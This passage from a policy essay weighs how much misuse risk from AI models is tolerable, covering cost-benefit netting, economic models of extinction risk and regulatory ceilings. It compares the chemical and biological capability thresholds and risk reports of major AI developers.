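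However, AI misuse adds risk, and people might demand more than everything they own to accept a large danger. The standard value may therefore be too low for large risks. Neither problem matters much for Righetti's main scenario, because 12,000 deaths among eight billion people add only 1.5 in a million to the average person's yearly risk.

Righetti's $100 billion counts only deaths, so it also leaves out economic damage. An analyst who counts economic gains from AI should count economic losses too. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10 percent of annual consumption, partly because pandemics can cause severe recessions.

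### The shipping ratio and company revenue

Few regulators have systematically compared costs and benefits to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found an exception in shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit society should receive for each death it accepts. The regulators took this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships.

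As a hypothetical example, if airlines earn $500 billion a year and accidents kill 500 people, the ratio is one death per $1 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a class of ships that earns $10 billion a year would be allowed to cause ten deaths a year, and an AI developer with $50 billion of annual revenue would be allowed to cause 50.

Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue misses many of AI's possible benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. It also misses most of what people gain from free services. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing from them, so the ratio would allow it no deaths, however useful the model was. Revenue can overstate benefits too, since it includes subscriptions paid by criminals and money that customers would otherwise have spent on a rival's equally good product. The ratio would also let the developer with the most sales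 cause the most deaths.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and adds a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

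*yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth from AI*

The model measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the value is about 6 years of consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop using the AI when the value reaches 10. With a 2 percent yearly risk, it should stop at 5, which is below today's value, so it should not use the AI at all.

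How quickly the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises slowly. It reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has an upper bound and the value of a year of life rises much faster. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

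In a second version, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from getting richer. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they directly offset the chance of dying. Poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption matters more to them.

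Jones is concerned with AI that escapes human control, but his rule also applies to misuse, since it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths add 1.5 in a million to each person's yearly risk. Jones's rule multiplies that risk by 6, so a permanent rise in consumption of about 0.001 percent for each year of use would justify the deaths. Almost any useful AI model might achieve that, so a regulator who weighed all economic growth against misuse would rarely restrict a model unless it risked a catastrophe.

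This result relies on two weak assumptions. It applies the American value of life to the whole world, and it assumes that restricting the dangerous capability would deprive society of the growth. It also treats extinction as equivalent to the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### Defenders and attackers with the same AI

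Defensive uses differ from economic benefits because they reduce the very harm that the limit covers. If hospitals use an AI model to block ransomware, the risk model should include that benefit as a lower chance that an attack succeeds, without converting it into dollars. An analyst who leaves it out overestimates the harm. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses is probably too high for this reason.

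In cyber security, finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who finds it first and how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install the fix. Suppose criminals need 30 days to build an attack once a flaw becomes public, and firms take 60 days to install the fix. Firms are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the firms' time to 40 days, firms are exposed for 39 days, even though they install the fix in a third less time. They would have to install it within 31 days to keep their exposure to 30 days.

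Evidence from 2025 suggests that AI is better at fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In the original tests on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, OpenAI's Codex agent fixed 90 percent of those it was given and exploited 32.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Code fixed 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. But a fix does nothing until somebody installs it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later to disrupt British hospitals. Old medical equipment and understaffed IT departments will still delay installation even when AI writes a fix in minutes.

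Giving defenders access to a model first can help them fix flaws that nobody else has found yet. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and organisations responsible for important software, instead of releasing it to the public. This let them look for flaws in their own products before criminals had an equally capable model. The advantage lasts only until a similar model becomes widely available, and small firms benefit only if their suppliers find and fix the flaws and the firms install the fixes.

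Restricting access also changes the calculation behind a limit. Suppose criminals steal some accounts, so a restricted release has 3 percent of the exposure of a public one. That is twice what Anterola and colleagues would permit, and it adds about $2 billion of losses a year. If the selected defenders prevent $5 billion of losses with the model, total losses fall by $3 billion. The release would exceed a limit that counts only the help to attackers, but meet one that also counts the losses prevented. The $5 billion is hypothetical, and a developer would need evidence of prevented attacks to justify such a figure.

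Defence takes longer in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December, after countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Designing a vaccine candidate took days, while trials and manufacturing took most of the year, so AI that only speeds up design would save little time.

One of Righetti's reviewers thought a vaccine could arrive faster than before if scientists knew the sequence from the start. If faster countermeasures cut the average death toll of an epidemic by a third, the permitted increase in attackers' success would rise by half, because it is calculated by dividing by the death toll. The countermeasures would also save lives in natural epidemics. But a developer should count these gains only once factories and health services could deliver them, since an attacker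 might benefit from the model years earlier.

### Objections to netting

The people who gain from an AI model may not be the people it harms. A software firm may save millions of dollars while somebody who has never used the model dies in an epidemic it helped cause. Airline passengers choose to fly, so aviation is a questionable source for a ratio of benefit to risk to apply to AI. Defenders of subtracting benefits from risks can reply that nearly every technology harms some bystanders and that societies would be much poorer if they banned every technology that did. Governments can also tax the gains to pay for protection.

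That reply justifies some risk to bystanders, but not unlimited risk, because nobody can compensate the dead. Regulators already set different limits depending on who is at risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

Benefits are as uncertain as harms. If a model would cause between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths a year and prevent between 1,000 and 100,000, an analyst cannot tell whether it does more good than harm. Leaving benefits out amounts to assuming they are zero, which does not remove the uncertainty. A better response is to consider which mistake would be easier to undo. Delaying a useful model for a year loses a year of benefits, which may include lives, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin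 of safety when the possible harm is more serious and irreversible.

Subtracting benefits from harms also gives developers a motive to exaggerate benefits, in addition to their existing motive to underestimate harm. A developer whose model exceeded a limit by 3,000 deaths could claim that its medical advice saved 5,000 lives. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer could always find another benefit to add. The rules on which effects count must therefore be the same for harms and benefits. If a regulator ignores jobs lost to AI because they are an indirect effect, it should also ignore growth that comes indirectly from cheaper software. Developers would have less opportunity to inflate benefits if the regulator counted them once, when setting the limit, rather than for each release.

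The most important objection to netting benefits against risk is that most benefits survive safeguards. Suppose a model brings $500 billion a year in benefits and adds $100 billion a year in biological risk, and that blocking detailed virology help for unverified users would remove $90 billion of the risk and cost $1 billion in lost research. The developer should block that help, even though the totals seem to justify releasing the model without restrictions. The choice depends on comparing $90 billion with $1 billion, and the $500 billion is almost irrelevant. The $90 billion figure is plausible for a model whose weights stay private, since the specialists surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues expected safeguards and screening of orders for genetic material to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

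Safeguards block some benefits. A filter that stops a criminal from writing an attack may also stop a security tester from checking a bank's defences, and verifying users excludes legitimate researchers without a well-known employer. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot reliably allow useful uses while blocking harmful ones, because users can remove the safeguards. Counting total benefits is therefore more reasonable when deciding whether to publish weights, but the developer should still exclude benefits that people could get from a hosted version.

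Jones's later work also favours spending on safety over accepting the risk in exchange for growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

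### Ceilings that benefits cannot raise

British safety regulators limit how far benefits and costs can affect a decision. They treat any risk above a ceiling as unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the ceiling, they require risk to be kept as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a regulator set a ceiling of 10,000 extra deaths a year from AI misuse. A developer whose model would add 12,000 would have to prevent at least 2,000 of them or hold the model back, even if it also expected the model to cure diseases. If safeguards cut the number to 9,000, the developer would still have to consider adding more. A safeguard that cost $2 billion a year and prevented 300 deaths a year would cost about $6.7 million per death prevented. That is less than half the Department of Transportation's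 value of a statistical life (VSL), so the developer would have to add it. A safeguard that cost $20 billion a year and prevented the same number would cost almost five times the VSL per death prevented, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was grossly disproportionate.

This arrangement uses the VSL only to compare safeguards, so an error in it changes how much a developer spends on reducing risk further below the ceiling but never allows a risk above it. The regulator still considers the benefits of AI when it sets the ceiling. The drawback is that a strict ceiling can block a model that would save more lives than it took. A regulator confident of such a benefit could openly raise the ceiling for every developer.

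## How capability thresholds are set in practice

A company that has stated no limit on deaths or losses usually starts from a misuse scenario. It works out what help an attacker would need and decides how much of that help a model may give before the company must add safeguards. The company then judges for itself whether a model has reached that point.

### The attacker and the task

The table shows the main thresholds four companies set for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's wording dates from 2026, and the others come from frameworks published in 2025.

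| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
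| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Executives, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Executives, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Google's internal governance bodies |
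| Meta, Critical | The attacker in a catastrophe scenario | Carry out an attack that only the model makes possible | Senior managers |

The companies set these thresholds in different ways. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so help that rival models already give still counts. Google DeepMind traces the main routes from a model to severe harm and looks for the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes. It stops developing a model that would uniquely enable one of them, and withholds a model that would significantly help an attacker towards one.

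Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" comes closest to the language of risk models, but the company does not quantify "severe". The thresholds describe the attacker and the weapon, but none of the four gives an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, or of how large an increase in their chance of success would be too much.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more openly than most companies, publishing each version. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not put a number on an acceptable level.

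Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update of the rewritten policy, explains that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could end up setting the pace. Anthropic now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and neither includes a probability. For known weapons, it commits to keeping at least its current level of safeguards. It recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

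An AI model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Righetti's model covers roughly the same group, but Righetti's threshold specifies a task, a time limit and a ten-point rise in success. Anthropic leaves the meaning of "significantly" to the judgment of whoever reads the test results.

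CB-2 covers novel weapons and is more specific. It depends on whether a team with, say, millions of dollars and recent doctorates from leading universities could use the model in place of a specialist who may be one of only a few hundred in the world. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline stays fixed as newer models spread.

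Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind, which its February risk report had described as moderately resourced groups making novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current wording covers less destructive weapons, which makes the threshold stricter, but a model now has to replace a rare expert, which makes it looser. Without a risk model, nobody can tell which change matters more, and Anthropic's change log does not estimate the effect of either.

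### Who judges, and on what evidence

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway.

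The policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. The trust can also request one. Crossing CB-2 alone would therefore not trigger an outside review.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models "potentially do meet" the CB-1 threshold, and kept its stricter safeguards on them. It had not run a new planning trial for Opus 4.6 and relied partly on the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it was still unsure because the skills of real attackers are unknown, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

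By October the company simply treated its new models as having reached CB-1. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises the judgments for three of them:

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Basis for the CB-2 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Its own assessment |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
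| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Estimated to be well below models that had not reached it |

Treating CB-1 as reached reduces the work needed to make the decision. Anthropic tested the weapons-related abilities of Haiku 5.5, a small model, only with automated tests, without human participants or outside experts. If the model is harmless, the downside is some unnecessary filtering.

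Saving effort on CB-2 is riskier, because there the comparison is a reason not to apply stricter safeguards. The judgments on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 depend on the judgment on Opus 5.5, so a mistake about that model would carry over to the other two. General ability can also be a misleading guide. On one part of one biology test, Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models, though it struggled with long, open-ended research.

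A threshold that describes a whole weapons project also makes it easier to conclude that a model falls short. A model reaches CB-2 only if it could replace the specialist from design to deployment, so testers can show that it has not by finding one stage at which it fails. Anthropic partly makes up for this by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. It gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, including limits on some legitimate biology research, although it judged that neither model had reached CB-2. The threshold did not require this, so outsiders cannot predict when the company will do it again.

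### Risk reports without probabilities

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published risk reports, which it plans to issue every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) describes them on its policy updates page as reports that "quantify risk". In the February report, Anthropic rates risk in words. It calls the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". Its discussion of these weapons gives no yearly probability of an attack or estimate of the deaths its models might cause.

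The report contains some of the numbers such an estimate would need. Anthropic repeats a 2025 forecast that reliable ways to bypass its filters would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It also reports that one life sciences company may have up to 10,000 users exempt from the filters. It does not combine these figures with an attempt rate or a death toll.

A verbal rating such as "very low" can cover a wide range of risks. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model helps cause an epidemic could fairly be called very low, but if the epidemic killed a million people, that chance would amount to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic also gives the same rating to the risk its own models add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With several developers, the second risk would normally be larger, but the shared rating doesn't show the difference.

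The August report raised two of the four ratings, neither above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. The rating for known weapons rose from "very low" to "low" because safeguards had failed, not because a model had become more capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so Anthropic had issued its February rating without knowing that some traffic was unfiltered. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull. Without a numerical estimate, readers can't tell how much the gap added to the risk.

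Outside reviewers can still challenge a rating expressed in words. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported the rating of "very low". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

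### The case for judgment

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 100 biology experts and students answered questions about creating biological threats, half of them with help from GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that such results were difficult to turn into a calibrated risk threshold.

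Since then, Righetti has published a way to do the conversion. Anthropic cites his report as preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, but stresses how uncertain such assessments are. There are still no attacks to calibrate the method against, and, as the section on uncertainty showed, different reasonable inputs can change a derived limit more than a thousandfold.

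Anthropic's experience supports the case for judgment. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and any model that might be dangerous. A year later the company dropped the number because it could not predict capabilities well enough to maintain that margin with confidence. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often. Its threshold for automated research is still partly numerical, based on a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice since February because readers disagreed about what the number meant.

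Testers also need thresholds they can apply. A laboratory can test whether a model helps students complete a task, but not whether it adds 25 deaths a year. Words such as "significantly" at least make it clear that the decision is a matter of opinion, whereas readers could mistake a figure like 0.03 percentage points for a measurement.

The incentive to produce low risk estimates is a weaker argument for using judgment instead of numerical thresholds. The executives who decide whether a model has crossed CB-2 also want to sell it, and a vague threshold gives them more room than a number would to decide in their own favour.

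### The case against judgment

Capability thresholds themselves ignore likelihood, which is the most familiar objection to them, but the reasoning around them takes more account of it. In the February report, Anthropic calls an attack with a novel weapon "highly unlikely" because it requires several improbable steps, but gives the threat priority because the damage could be so great. Readers cannot check how the company weighed likelihood against damage. A step it calls improbable might have a chance of 1 in 5 or 1 in 500, and if an attack required three such steps, the estimates of its overall probability would differ by a factor of a million.

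Setting thresholds separately for each danger can also permit very different amounts of harm. Anthropic's policy covers four dangers: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. It does not include criminal hacking, although Anthropic addresses that under other rules and restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues expect public access to such a model to cause $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, that is equivalent to about 4,800 deaths, compared with about 12,000 in Righetti's main scenario. If both estimates are roughly right, the harms differ by a factor of less than three, but only one of the two dangers has a threshold in Anthropic's main policy.

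When a company relies on judgment, outsiders also cannot see how much risk it has accepted. The revised policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In February the company concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", mainly because staying at the frontier lets it do useful things such as informing the public and making safety practices workable. A critic could not tell whether they disagreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, the value of the benefits or how much risk is tolerable.

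### Letting estimates inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They would treat risk estimates as one of several considerations in setting those thresholds, and give the estimates more weight as they become more reliable. They also think risk thresholds help companies allocate safety resources consistently and avoid committing too early to particular safeguards.

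The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce, and building in a margin of safety. One way to add a margin is to act when the upper end of a test's uncertainty range reaches the threshold. This rule would have triggered safeguards at Righetti's ten-point threshold after the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, because the upper end of the trial's range was slightly above ten points. A larger trial with a narrower range might not have triggered them, so the margin gives developers a reason to gather better evidence.

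In established risk management, an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging AI safety practices may not fit this process and could undermine it. Anthropic's reports illustrate the concern. The company estimates the risk in words and then decides whether it is acceptable, without having said beforehand what rating would be too high. Committing in advance to pause a release at, say, a rating of "moderate" would be a small improvement that requires no new data.

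### Reading a threshold backward

A company that is unwilling to derive a threshold from a tolerable level of harm can still check what its chosen threshold implies. Suppose it adopts Righetti's ten-point threshold as the trigger for safeguards. A model just short of that mark needs no additional safeguards, so its risk is roughly the most the company has agreed to accept without them. In Righetti's main scenario that is about 12,000 extra deaths a year. The figure depends on how the analyst reads his model:

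| Reading | Extra deaths a year just below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Medians of the six specialists who reviewed the model | 2,000 |
| Only the graduates' laboratory success changes | 7,800 |
| Righetti's published medians | 12,000 |
| Approximate means for the same scenario | 50,000 |

Even the lowest figure is 80 times the example limit of 25 deaths a year used in earlier sections, so a manager who thought that limit was about right would find a ten-point threshold far too loose.

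The same check works, more crudely, for Anthropic's 2025 cut-off of a 2.8-fold uplift in a planning trial. If attacks rose in proportion to plan scores, a model at that cut-off would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, given Righetti's baseline of 2,000. The estimate falls to about 1,000 if the model helps only people without doctorates in biology, who carry out roughly a quarter of the attacks in his baseline. Since plan scores are a poor guide to successful attacks, the true figure could be close to zero or much higher.

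Working backward from a threshold to the risk it accepts also shows that this risk is greatest just below the threshold. Suppose safeguards remove nine-tenths of the added risk, as the specialists surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues expected. A model just below the threshold, without safeguards, would add 12,000 deaths a year, while a model twice as dangerous, with safeguards, would add 2,400. The less dangerous model would cause five times as many deaths because it isn't required to have safeguards. Anthropic avoids this problem, without needing an exact threshold, by treating even its small Haiku model as having reached CB-1.
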